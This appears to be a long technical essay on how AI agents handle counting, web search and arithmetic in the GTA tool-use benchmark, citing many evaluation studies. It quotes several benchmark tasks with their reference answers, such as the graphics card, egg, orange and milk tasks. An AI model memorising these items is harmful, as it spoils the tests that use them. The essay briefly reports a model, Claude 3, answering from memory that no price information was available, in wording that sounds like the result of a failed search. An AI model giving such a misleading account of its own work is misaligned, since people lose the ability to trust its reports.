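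Other counters produce a density map, which assigns a value $D(x, y)$ to every point in the image. Each object should contribute about 1 in total, so the count is the sum over the whole image, $c = \int D(x,y)\,dA$. This works well for crowds, but it doesn't give a list of separate objects to check.

It is unclear which method CountGivenObject uses. AgentLego's list of documented tools does not include the tool. In Wang and colleagues' setup instructions, the command that starts GTA's tools also loads an extra file, benchmark.py, which may contain the counting tool.

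The most similar documented tool is TextToBbox, which seems to be the tool that GTA calls DetectGivenObject. In AgentLego's code, it runs GLIP, a detector that matches phrases with image regions. When the caller asks for all matching objects, the tool returns every box with a score above 0.5. A counter could be this tool plus one line that counts the boxes, but that is a guess.

The code also shows that much depends on settings an agent may not know about. By default, TextToBbox returns only the best box and doesn't apply the threshold to it. An agent that looks for a graphics card in a picture of men could therefore get the position of something else, with a low score as the only warning. The message "No object found" appears only if the detector proposes no boxes. If it proposes boxes but none score above 0.5, a request for all objects returns an empty string.

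### Choosing the label

In the graphics card task, GPT-3.5 named the thing to be bought instead of the buyers. One way to avoid this is to write out the calculation with its units before calling any tool:

total dollars = dollars per card × cards per man × number of men

The number of cards per man, one, is in the question, and the price comes from the search. The picture is needed only to count the men, so the label has to be "men".

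A label can also be too broad. In the reference steps for this task, the solver counts the "people" in the photo, although the question is about the men. Both labels give the same count here, but if a woman had been standing next to the three men, counting "people" would have given 4 and a total of $2,396. A label such as "man with glasses" would be too narrow and could leave out some of the buyers.

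Some questions require a narrow label, which is harder for a counter. *Referring Expression Counting* (2024) treats this as a separate task, in which the counter must distinguish objects of the same class by their attributes. Its dataset has 8,011 images and 17,122 descriptions.

An agent can avoid the problem by splitting the work. In one example task that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, the question is what percentage of the people in a picture wear helmets. The reference steps detect all the people, describe each one, and then calculate the percentage, rather than counting "people with helmets" directly. The answer is 62.5%, which would fit five people out of eight. This takes more calls, but the agent can see the judgement about each person.

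Splitting a count can also cause errors. In another example, the task is to find the total number of mother swans and baby swans, and the reference steps count the two groups separately and add them to get 7. If the tool also counted the young birds under the label for the mothers, the sum would be too high. A single call with the label "swan" avoids double counting but might miss the young birds, which look different.

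A third example gives the prices of an apple ($0.80), a pear ($1) and a banana ($0.90), and the task is to find the total cost of the fruits in a picture, which are all apples. The reference steps identify the fruit and then count it, and the answer of $7.20 implies nine apples. An agent that skipped the first step could call the counter once for each of the three fruits. A perfect counter would return 9, 0 and 0, so the total would still be correct. But if the counter ignored the label and returned 9 every time, the total would be 9 × ($0.80 + $1 + $0.90) = $24.30.

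### Counters that ignore the label

Some counters do behave like this. In *Does it Really Count?*, Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues (2026) tested ten text-prompted counters with PrACo++, a set of tests that extends the PrACo benchmark from *Mind the Prompt* (2024).

In the negative-label test, the counter receives an image and the name of something that isn't in it, so the correct count is always 0. The researchers used FSC-147, a standard collection of 6,135 images in 147 categories. They left out images with several kinds of object. For each remaining image, they asked about every category that didn't appear in it.

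They report two measures. The first, NMN, compares the false counts with the number of real objects in the picture:

$$\text{NMN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}_i|}\sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_i}\frac{M(I_i, n)}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of absent labels for image $I_i$, $M(I_i, n)$ is the count the model returns for label $n$, and $T_i$ is the true number of objects in the image. A perfect counter scores 0. A score of 1 means the counts for absent objects are, on average, as high as the number of real ones.

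The second measure, PCCN, is the share of images in which the count for the correct label is closer to the true count than the counts for absent labels are on average. The table shows both measures for six of the ten counters, along with the usual quality measure, mean absolute error for objects that are present.

| Counter | Mean absolute error | NMN | PCCN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Count | 17.59 | 1.27 | 38.13 |
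| UPC | 15.82 | 1.21 | 61.43 |
| CounTX | 15.92 | 0.95 | 64.51 |
| GroundingREC | 22.67 | 0.35 | 92.86 |
| CountGD | 15.95 | 0.11 | 93.36 |
| DAVE | 15.23 | 0.08 | 97.62 |

UPC and CountGD have almost the same error on objects that are present, but UPC's false counts for absent objects are about eleven times as high. Someone choosing between them by the usual measure would miss this difference. GroundingREC has the highest error of the six on present objects but still handles absent objects fairly well.

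Pacini and colleagues think the problem comes partly from the history of these methods. Many developed from counters where the user marks an example of the object in the image, so the object is always there. The standard datasets also mostly show one kind of object per picture, so a counter can do well on them by counting whatever stands out.

MUCCA, a dataset for testing counting in pictures with several kinds of object, contains 200 photographs with 11,576 marked objects. Each photograph shows between two and seven categories, such as blueberries next to raspberries. Correct totals don't show that a counter identified the objects correctly. In a picture of three pears and three apples, it could mistake every pear for an apple and every apple for a pear, and both totals would still be 3.

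The researchers therefore divide each image into four parts and compare the predicted count with the true count in each part. Their precision measure is the share of the predicted count that matches real objects of the requested kind. GroundingREC scored 0.71, and the other nine counters scored between 0.34 and 0.53. For most of these nine, roughly half or more of the predicted count did not match such objects.

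CountGD shows that a counter can pass one test and do badly on the other. On MUCCA it had the lowest NMN of all, 0.09, so it rarely counted absent objects, but its precision was 0.50 and its PCCN fell to 53%. Because its counts for absent labels were close to 0, the low PCCN means that in almost half of the images its count for the correct label was about as far from the true count as an answer of 0 would have been.

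For some counters, including CLIP-Count and CounTX, false counts increased when the absent object's label was similar in meaning to something in the picture. Asking these counters for raspberries in a picture of blueberries is therefore riskier than asking for cars. UPC's errors depended less on similarity but were high anyway.

These results may not carry over to GTA. The test images often show dozens of objects, while many GTA pictures show only a few, and CountGivenObject may not resemble any of the ten counters. The tool returned 0 when GPT-3.5 called it to count graphics cards, so it passed a negative-label test at least once. If it had behaved like CLIP-Count, it might have returned about 3, and GPT-3.5 could then have calculated the correct total despite using the wrong label.

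### What a count of 0 means

A count of 0 can arise in at least four ways:

- The picture contains none of the objects, and that is what the user wanted to know.
- The picture contains none of them because the agent asked for the wrong thing.
- The objects are there, but their scores are below the threshold.
- The objects are there, but the tool can't connect the words with them, for example because the label is an unfamiliar product name.

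The tool returns the same number each time, so the agent has to use the question to tell these cases apart.

A careful agent would first check whether the question indicates that the object is in the picture. If it doesn't, as with GPT-3.5's graphics cards, a count of 0 is unsurprising, and the agent would next try a label for something that the question does indicate is there.

If the question says the object is in the picture, the agent can try a more common word, such as "bottle" instead of the name of a drink. It can also ask for a description of the picture, or use the detection tool and check its scores. In the graphics card task, the agent probably had no description or detection tool, so it could only try another label.

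Control questions can also help an agent check the counting tool. If the tool returns 3 for "men" and 0 for "giraffe", the agent has some evidence that the tool responds to the label. If it returns 3 for both, the agent shouldn't rely on either number.

A count of 0 can also be correct, as when a user asks how many eggs in a box are broken and none are. An agent that treats every 0 as a mistake and keeps changing the label will eventually get a positive number, especially from a counter with a high NMN. Trying two or three labels with the same meaning is probably enough before the agent accepts that the count is 0.

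### Counting without a tool

The models in the original GTA tests worked only with text, so they needed tools to get any information from an image. Current models often accept images and can count objects without a tool.

Language models have become fairly good at counting objects in images. On the *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, a company that sells image recognition software, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3% as of the 19 November 2026 update. The differences at the top are too small to mean much. Individual runs of the two leading models scored between 91.9% and 94.6%, and the reported values fit a test of 74 questions, in which one more correct answer adds 1.35 percentage points.

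Even the best of these models gets about one count in 14 wrong, and users can't tell from a single percentage whether the errors occur with four bottles or with a full shelf. Researchers can investigate this with *UNICBench* (2026), a benchmark for counting in images, text and audio. It gives each question a difficulty level and, for images, records the position of every object, so researchers can check which objects a model had to find.

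A model that can count with or without a tool has to decide when the tool is worth using. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model called AutoTool to make this decision. AutoTool is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model, and its main tool is a zoom that enlarges part of the image. The model does the counting itself whether or not it zooms. It begins each response with a marker showing whether it will use the zoom.

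Two of the failures that Ma and colleagues publish are counting errors:

- Asked how many computers are on a table, the model reasoned that it could see four and didn't need a tool. There were five.
- Asked how many dogs somebody was walking, it answered three without zooming in. A small white dog between a black one and a yellow one made four.

In both cases the model judged the count to be easy after a first look that had missed the object. A dog the model hasn't noticed can't make the question seem difficult, so the model had no reason to look more closely.

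The training rewards may also contribute to the problem by discouraging the model from zooming in when doing so would improve accuracy only slightly. At the end of training, a correct answer earns 2 points with or without the zoom, while a wrong answer earns 0 points without it and −0.6 with it. If the model would be right 80% of the time without zooming in, it can expect 1.6 points. With the zoom and an accuracy of $p$, it can expect $2p - 0.6(1-p)$, which exceeds 1.6 only if $p$ is above about 85%. But Ma and colleagues tried penalties from zero to above 0.6, and accuracy hardly changed, so the penalty is probably not the main cause.

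They also made the model always zoom in, never zoom in, or zoom in only when it would have chosen not to. The three test sets contain high-resolution images and questions mainly about the attributes, number and positions of objects.

| Use of the zoom | HRbench-4K (%) | HRbench-8K (%) | V* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 77.3 | 73.9 | 89.5 |
| Never | 75.6 | 72.4 | 86.9 |
| Model decides | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |
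| Opposite of the model's decision | 75.0 | 71.9 | 85.3 |

The model does better when it follows its own decisions about zooming than when it does the opposite, so it has learned something about when the zoom helps. But its decisions are hardly better than zooming in every time, and on HRbench-4K they are slightly worse. The main benefit is speed. AutoTool took 33 minutes on HRbench-8K, while DeepEyes, a similar model that zooms in for every question, took 53. For a count that goes into a calculation, always zooming in would probably be worth the extra time. These figures don't separate counting from other questions, so the benefit for counting alone could be larger or smaller.

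More tool use does not always improve accuracy. On POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present in an image, DeepEyes scored 86.0%, below the 87.2% of the untrained base model, while AutoTool scored 88.9%. An agent could check a count of 0 by putting the same kind of question to a multimodal model, but about one answer in nine is likely to be wrong.

### Six eggs or a dozen

An agent with two ways of counting can get two different counts. In GTA's egg task, the description tool reports a dozen eggs in the box, while CountGivenObject returns 6 for the label "egg".

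The recipe lists one egg, but the text the solver retrieved from it doesn't give the number of servings. The reference solution assumes one serving per recipe, so the user's twelve servings need 12 eggs. If a box holds $b$ eggs, the user needs $12/b$ boxes, rounded up.

Any count from 6 to 11 leads to two boxes, so an agent with counts of 6 and 8 could answer without finding out which was right. A count of 5 would lead to three boxes. An agent can check whether a conflict between counts affects the answer, as it does in this case, before making more calls to resolve it.

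The reference solution uses the count of 6 and never mentions the conflict with the description. That was the right choice given the tool results. CountGivenObject only counts objects, while the description tool writes general prose, in which "a dozen eggs" is a common phrase. The description tool may have produced the phrase because it usually goes with boxes of eggs, without counting them.

The rest of its output is also doubtful. It describes the eggs as possibly at different stages of development, which nobody could see in a photo of a box. For the recipe picture, it lists three tomatoes in particular positions, although the text in the picture mentions tomato only once.

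An agent could weigh the two results by asking how likely they would be for each box size. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the description tool reports a dozen for 30% of six-egg boxes and 90% of twelve-egg boxes. Suppose also that the counter returns 6 for 90% of six-egg boxes but only 2% of twelve-egg boxes, because a counter that overlooks some eggs is more likely to return 10 or 11 than exactly half. If both sizes are equally common and the two tools make their errors independently, the odds in favour of six eggs are

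$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.02} = 15$$

or 15 to 1. The exact numbers don't matter much. The description is weak evidence because the tool would often report a dozen in either case.

The agent could also collect more evidence with the task's text-reading tool, since egg boxes often have the number of eggs printed on them. Calling the counter again with "eggs" would show whether the result depends on the exact wording, but this would be weaker evidence because the same detector could make the same mistake twice. Averaging the two counts would be useless, because 9 is not a likely size for either box.

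If the conflict remains, the agent can include the count in its answer by telling the user to buy two boxes if each holds six eggs. The user can then check the box and correct the answer if the count was wrong.

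## The search step: asking for the right fact at the right date

After counting three men, an agent still needs the price of the card. It has to decide to search, write a query, choose how many results to read, pick the right number from the text, and check where and when that number applied. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong price even if the search tool works.

### Deciding to search

The graphics card question names a website, which makes the need for a search fairly obvious. Many requests give no such hint. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents look for recent changes that a request doesn't mention. For each change, a language model wrote two questions. The direct question was about the change itself, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists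 could write a new foreword for an anthology. Hoare would be a wrong answer to the indirect question.

The researchers tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, nearly all configurations answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. The indirect questions were much harder. The table shows the median drop in accuracy from direct to indirect questions when the models used their built-in search.

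| Type of change | Drop at low effort (points) | Drop at high effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a public figure | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| End of a term of office | 18.7 | 15.0 |

Most failures on questions about deaths happened because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these questions, while the other models skipped the search for less than 8%. GPT-5.4 skipped it for 58.5% at low effort but only 2.5% at high effort, where it had the best accuracy of all the models.

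These drops were measured on questions that the model consistently answers wrong from memory, so they don't represent ordinary requests. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model, with search switched off, named the outdated person every time.

The same product can also search on one occasion and not on another. In January 2026, *Wired* got a response from a version of ChatGPT stating that the United States had not invaded Venezuela, and attributed the error to the age of the training data. Columbia Journalism Review reports that researchers at the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack and got the right answer, because ChatGPT searched the web. Old training data explain why the model's stored information was wrong, but not why ChatGPT answered *Wired* without searching.

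Skipping the search makes answers about news much less accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a test with questions about the United States and Canada over two weeks in February 2026. Switching off web search reduced accuracy by 31% (GPT-5) to 46% (Grok 4).

### Writing the query when the year is missing

The graphics card question contains the phrase "in January". A model can't determine the current date unless the prompt or a tool supplies it, and the example prompt that Wang and colleagues print contains no date.

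Four models wrote a search query for this question, and none included the correct year, 2024. GPT-4o and Claude 3 added 2023, while GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B gave "January" without a year.

The year 2023 probably comes from the age of the training data. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives September 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the last January before the cutoff was January 2023. GPT-4o's search results corrected the mistake. Claude 3's search never ran, and it concluded that the card did not exist yet.

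Putting the date in the prompt may not fully solve the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present. The first is to ask the model, and the second is to have it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and find the year at which "is" or "will" becomes more likely than "was". Across 13 models without instruction training, the year found by the second method was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data.

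The researchers then used a system prompt to tell models that it was a different year. When asked, the models gave the new year in 94.6% of cases, but their implicit year matched it in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state the right year and still use verb tenses that fit an earlier one. The experiment didn't include search queries, so it is unclear which of the two years models would use in them.

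Users have reported wrong years in queries from newer models too. In the forum thread *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (May 2025), a programmer writes that Claude Sonnet 4 always seemed to add "2024" to its searches. Telling it the date seemed to help. This is only an anecdote, but developers of chat software have run into a similar problem. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, a correction to the open-source chat program chat-ui, concerns a prompt that told models to "use actual year for past events, not today's year". Models treated this as a ban on the current year and filled in old dates from their training data.

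The chat-ui error is more serious than GPT-4o's because the old dates went into a date filter. A filter with the wrong year removes the right page from the results, whereas a wrong year among the search words only affects the ranking, and a page that matches the product name can still come first. GTA's search tool has no date filter, which probably helped GPT-4o.

Some models skip the search and open a web address from memory. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, found that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to read were on sites that had not come up in its earlier searches. These attempts failed much more often than attempts to open pages found by searching, because the address didn't exist or the site blocked automated visits.

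### How many results to read

In the graphics card task, three of the four search queries requested one result, and Claude 3's query requested three. The sample code for GTA's annotators requests four results in a search for the vitamin C content of oranges.

More results give the agent something to compare, but they also contain more wrong numbers. Pham and colleagues measured this with one useful document and a varying number of documents that looked relevant but didn't help. These are the accuracies when the useful document came first:

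| Model | 12 unhelpful documents (%) | 20 (%) | 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

All three are small, older models, and the questions were deliberately hard. The table still shows why an agent shouldn't request as many results as possible. To find the price of one product on one site, three to five results are probably enough.

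The agent also has to decide whether to open the pages it finds. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 7,000 runs on questions whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. In 20% of the failures, the agent relied on the short extracts in the search results without opening the page. GTA's search tool returns only such extracts, so its agents must rely on them. *VistaHop* (2026), a newer benchmark for visual search, takes the first three results, tries to fetch each page and gives the agent a summary of its text.

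### Picking the value from the text

A search result can come from the right page and still leave out what the agent needs to check it. The extract that GPT-4 received includes the price of $599 and the date "January 17th", but no year. The year is in the publication date below the headline of Burnes and Pacelli's page. GPT-4 could confirm the month and the source from the extract, but it had to assume the year.

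Other questions require the model to choose between several correct values. One of GTA's example tasks shows an orange and asks how many grams of this fruit would cover the recommended daily vitamin C intake of a 23-year-old woman. The first search gives 53 mg per 100 grams of orange. The second gives two recommendations, 75 mg for women and 90 mg for men. The correct answer is 142 grams, but a model that uses the recommendation for men will get 170, even though that recommendation comes from the correct page.

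Current products also make errors of this kind. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* describes models that confused the date of an event with the date of the article, or the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. Some changed the numbers in an article. One converted 2,500 miles to 4,096 kilometres instead of about 4,023. In 8.2% of all errors, and 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's, the model replaced the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning, although Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy was high.

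### Four causes of a wrong or missing price

When an agent has no price or the wrong one, the cause may be the model, the page or the search, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | Example from the graphics card task | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated model memory | The training data end before January 2024, so the model treats the card as unreleased | Search before concluding that a product doesn't exist |
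| Outdated web page | An article still gives $599 for the older RTX 4070, whose price was due to fall to $549 | Compare the date of the page with the date in the question |
| Page changed since the task was written | NVIDIA changes the price on its product page or removes the card | Look for a dated page, such as the launch announcement |
| Empty or failed search | The tool returns an error, nothing at all, or pages without the price | Change the query, or report that the price is missing |

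The cause of a failure is often unclear from the final answer alone. For example, Claude 3 wrote from memory that no price information was available, but its statement sounds like the result of a failed search.

GPT-4o's search results included NVIDIA's page for the whole family of cards, which sellers normally keep up to date. NVIDIA warns in its press release, *GeForce RTX 40 SUPER Series* (2024), that prices can change without notice. An agent that opens the product page in 2026 may therefore find a different price from the January 2024 one, which is still in the press release.

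Whether a page is outdated also depends on the question. The announcement from January 2024 can answer a question about that month but may be wrong for one about today's price. The agent should use a page only if its information was valid on the date the question concerns. Pages usually show when they were written, which is at best the start of the period in which their information is valid, and they rarely show when that period ends.

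### What outdated pages do to correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. It uses 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had replaced earlier information. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts for four decades to defer to government agencies, so a document from before the ruling supports the old answer.

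Each model first answered a question without any document. If it was right, it answered again with one outdated document in the prompt. In one comparison, a Qwen model then answered wrongly in 37% of cases and a Llama model in 30%. When the models were also told to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 is much more recent, but one outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

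The highest rates partly reflect models following an instruction to prefer the document. The rates of 30% and 37% come from a neutral prompt, which is closer to an ordinary search. But a search usually returns several results, which may include a newer page that contradicts the old one.

A second experiment with 50 cases changed only the date of the question, so the same document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. When the prompt gave only dates, four open models adjusted their answers only slightly. The two larger models did far better when the prompt also stated when the old information stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. These two models could apply an end date but rarely worked one out from the other dates in the prompt.

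Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results partly by date, which reduced overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. A simple preference for new pages could hurt on the graphics card question, because it asks about a past month and the newest price may be wrong.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct page. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that all five models tested resisted a contradicting text more when the fact was well known. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were less likely to update facts that change regularly than facts that never change. This is a problem for questions about prices, because the main reason to search is to get facts that change.

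### Conflicting and unhelpful results

For SealQA, researchers wrote 254 questions designed to make a search return either a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer. They revised each question until several models failed on it repeatedly. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 37.8 | 63.8 |
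| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

On the hardest 111 questions, GPT-5 scored 43.2% with search and GPT-4.1 scored 0%. GPT-4.1 got none right because Pham and colleagues kept only questions that it and several other models had failed in 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 came out later, and they warn that it may have been exposed to the published questions.

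Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. The loss came from older and unchanging facts, where its memory had been fairly good. On questions whose answers change within a year, it gained 1.6 points. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right without search with probability $p$, search overturns a share $f$ of its correct answers, and search corrects a share $g$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy with search is

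$$p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

The same search results can help one model and harm another. With $f = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$, search raises one model's accuracy from 20% to 58% but lowers another's from 90% to 86%.

How the results reach the model also matters. The GPT models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search, while for the other two, software added Google results to the prompt. When GPT-4.1 received results this way, its accuracy was 14.6%, slightly lower than without search. Part of DeepSeek-R1's loss of accuracy may therefore come from how it received the results.

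GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 missed more than half the questions even when Pham and colleagues gave them only documents that supported the correct answer, scoring 48.0% and 49.2%. People also found the questions hard. Five researchers who had Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best of them scored 64%.

Unhelpful search results, which contained no correct answer, hurt accuracy slightly more than conflicting ones. o3 scored 30.0% with unhelpful results and 34.7% with conflicting ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 18.2% and 22.2%. The questions with unhelpful results were also a little harder without search, which explains some of the difference.

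*TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark for questions about particular periods, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Llama-3-70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents. Every real retrieval method lowered that score, by up to 3.5 points, while ideal documents raised it to 80.5. The paper suggests that documents from the wrong period misled the model, but it didn't test this explanation separately.

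### GTA's rules and the graphics card question

GTA's search questions must require a search, but their answers must stay the same over time. These rules are hard to satisfy together because the first favours facts that change. The questions therefore name a time, a web page or an organisation to keep the answer fixed.

The graphics card question names NVIDIA's official website but gives "January" without a year. Wang and colleagues built the dataset in 2023 and 2024, and someone reading the question in spring 2024 would have assumed it meant January 2024. A reader in 2026 would probably assume January 2026. Even for the intended month, the answer depends on the day, because NVIDIA didn't announce the price until 8 January and started selling the card on the 17th.

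The question also doesn't fully meet the rule that it must require a search. DeepSeek-67B gave the price of $599 without one, and newer models are more likely to know it. According to Pham and colleagues, GPT-4.1's training data run to May 2024, four months after the launch. Any question about a fixed past fact becomes easier to answer from memory as models are trained on later data, so requiring a constant answer makes it gradually harder to ensure that the question needs a search.

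Two of GTA's other examples have related problems:

- A picture shows a computer processor, and the user asks how many cores it has. The answer, 16, will never change, but the question names no source or date, and a model may know the answer without searching.
- A picture shows an airline's name, and the user asks how many Boeing 787-8 aircraft the airline owned on 31 December 2023. The date is exact, but the annotators took the answer, 36, from the Wikipedia article on All Nippon Airways. Editors update such articles, so a later version may give only the current number.

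The annotators saved a screenshot of each answer, so researchers can check what the page showed at the time, but the screenshots don't help an agent that searches later. The graphics card question would be better if it asked for the starting price in NVIDIA's January 2024 announcement. That would specify the year and point to a page that is unlikely to change, although newer models could still have learned the price in training.

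### Live search or a fixed collection

GTA's end-to-end mode uses live Google results, so a model tested in 2026 searches a different web from the one GPT-4 searched in 2024. Live search is realistic, because users' agents also have to deal with new pages, changed rankings and blocked sites. But if a score changes between two dates, researchers can't easily tell whether the model or the web caused the change.

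*TimeWarp* (2026) lists further difficulties, including tests that block automated visitors and changes to the data that make the reference answer wrong. Checking an agent's sources afterwards is also unreliable because, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) notes, the cited pages may have changed, moved or disappeared. *LongSearchEval* revisits these pages and therefore saves extracts from them. VistaHop puts a date into any question whose answer could change, and it logs each query, the ranked results and the time of retrieval.

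Some tests have every agent search the same stored documents instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses a fixed, human-checked collection that includes both supporting and misleading documents. *RAVine* (2025) uses about 11 million stored web pages. Researchers can repeat such a test exactly and compare search methods fairly. But the collection contains nothing newer than its own date, and searching it involves none of the access problems of the live web. An agent could do well on such a test and still fail to notice that a product page has changed.

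Stored results are also useful for training. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used records of earlier tool calls to train an agent to answer questions about images, which was much cheaper than running new searches. It also discarded training questions whose answers were likely to change.

Zhou and colleagues keep the search live and update the reference answer instead. Each of their 320 Chinese questions has a program that extracts the correct answer from an official website at the time of the test. This approach suits questions such as the average temperature over the past three days. An agent based on Claude 4.5 writes the programs, and its framework can repair them automatically when websites change their layout. FreshQA, an earlier benchmark, relied on people to recheck its answers every week. The best models scored only about 46% on the Chinese questions.

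There is little direct evidence on how much scores drift over time. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared two snapshots of a collection of programming documentation. In the later one, 202 of 203 questions still had supporting documents, and search systems ranked in much the same order as before. The collection was unusually robust because code that disappeared from one project often survived in another, a kind of backup that prices don't have.

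*Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) varied the period covered by a search tool that agents used to complete the abstracts of scientific papers. The period affected how well the agents did, though the choice of model and an instruction to reason step by step reduced the effect. This suggests that changes in the web alone can alter an agent's score, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for GTA. To measure it, researchers could run the same model on GTA's search questions at several dates, using both live and saved results each time.

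## The arithmetic step and how earlier errors combine in the total

Once an agent has a count and a price, it writes an expression and sends it to the calculator. The calculator prevents calculation errors, but it can't check whether the expression fits the question, because it receives only numbers and operation symbols. Both "3 * 799" and "3 * 599" are valid inputs, whichever price is correct.

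### Errors in the expression

In GTA's orange task, the woman needs 75 mg of vitamin C a day, and 100 grams of orange contain 53 mg, so she would have to eat

$$\frac{75\ \text{mg}}{53\ \text{mg}} \times 100\ \text{g} = 141.5\ \text{g}$$

To the nearest gram, the answer is 142. A model can get the expression wrong in several ways, and the calculator evaluates all of them correctly:

| Mistake | Expression | Result |
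|---|---|---|
| None | 75 / 53 * 100 | 141.51 |
| Wrong operand (the recommendation for men) | 90 / 53 * 100 | 169.81 |
| Ratio upside down | 53 / 75 * 100 | 70.67 |
| Missing factor of 100 | 75 / 53 | 1.42 |
| Mixed units (milligrams needed, grams contained) | 75 / 0.053 * 100 | 141,509.43 |
| Rounding too early (0.53 mg per gram becomes 0.5) | 75 / 0.5 | 150 |

A plausibility check would catch the mixed units, because nobody needs 141 kilograms of oranges a day. Writing out the units would reveal the missing factor, since 75 mg divided by 53 mg is not a weight. The upside-down ratio passes the unit check but gives an answer below 100 grams, which must be wrong because 100 grams contain less than she needs. The results of 150 and 169.81 pass all these checks, so the agent has to recheck its inputs to find those mistakes.

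The model also does the final rounding. The question asks for the nearest gram, while the written reference steps call for rounding up. Both give 142 here, but they would differ for 141.2. Cutting off the decimals gives 141 grams, which contain only 74.7 mg.

The right operand sometimes depends on a single phrase in the question. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the user shows a dairy cow and asks how many gallons of milk it can produce "at most" in 725 days, according to Midwest Dairy. Midwest Dairy gives a range of 6 to 7 gallons a day, so the answer is 725 × 7 = 5,075. An agent that used the middle of the range would get 4,712.5.

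For the soft drink task, the paper gives the answer of 135 grams but neither the number of bottles nor the sugar content. Three bottles of 500 grams, with 9 grams of sugar per 100 grams, would produce it:

3 × 5 × 9 = 135

This is a reconstruction, and other values are possible. Two bottles would require 13.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams, and four would require 6.75.

If the reconstruction is right, leaving out the bottle size gives 3 × 9 = 27 grams, and leaving out the count gives 45 grams. Both totals look reasonable. Forgetting that the sugar content is per 100 grams gives 3 × 500 × 9 = 13,500 grams, which is impossible because the bottles hold only 1,500 grams of drink. The sugar content also has to be quite exact because the calculation multiplies it by 15. A source that gives 9.1 grams instead of 9 changes the total from 135 grams to 136.5.

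### Do models use a calculator, and does it help?

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 532 tedious tasks on simulated websites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. For 215 tasks that involve calculation, it also tested a version whose prompt gave the address of an online calculator.

| Model | Accuracy without calculator (%) | Accuracy with calculator (%) | Times used |
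|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 118 |
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 47.4 | 2 |

GPT-5 solved about six fewer tasks when it had the calculator, but it used the tool only twice, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as chance or the longer prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 used the calculator much more but did no better. Miyai and colleagues found that agents often used the calculator for simple sums that didn't require it.

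This calculator was a web page that the agent had to open and operate, which used up some of the 50 steps allowed per task. GTA's calculator needs only one call, so the result may not fully apply to GTA.

A more important reason is probably that calculation errors rarely caused the failures. GPT-5 made very few of them. In one task with more than 100 product categories, its average price was wrong only in the second decimal place. More often it miscounted posts, answered before it had looked at every page, or forgot to sort or filter a list. Gemini 2.5 Pro made noticeably more calculation errors when it had to add or multiply more than fifteen numbers, but a typical GTA calculation has two or three. Humans solved only about half of the tasks they tried, and they also miscounted and missed instructions.

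Reasoning before acting made a much larger difference. On a smaller set of tasks, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to the default increased its accuracy on calculation tasks from 17.4% to 52.2%. Turning on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 increased its accuracy from 23.9% to 37.0%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 46 calculation tasks, so they are rough estimates. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at arithmetic.

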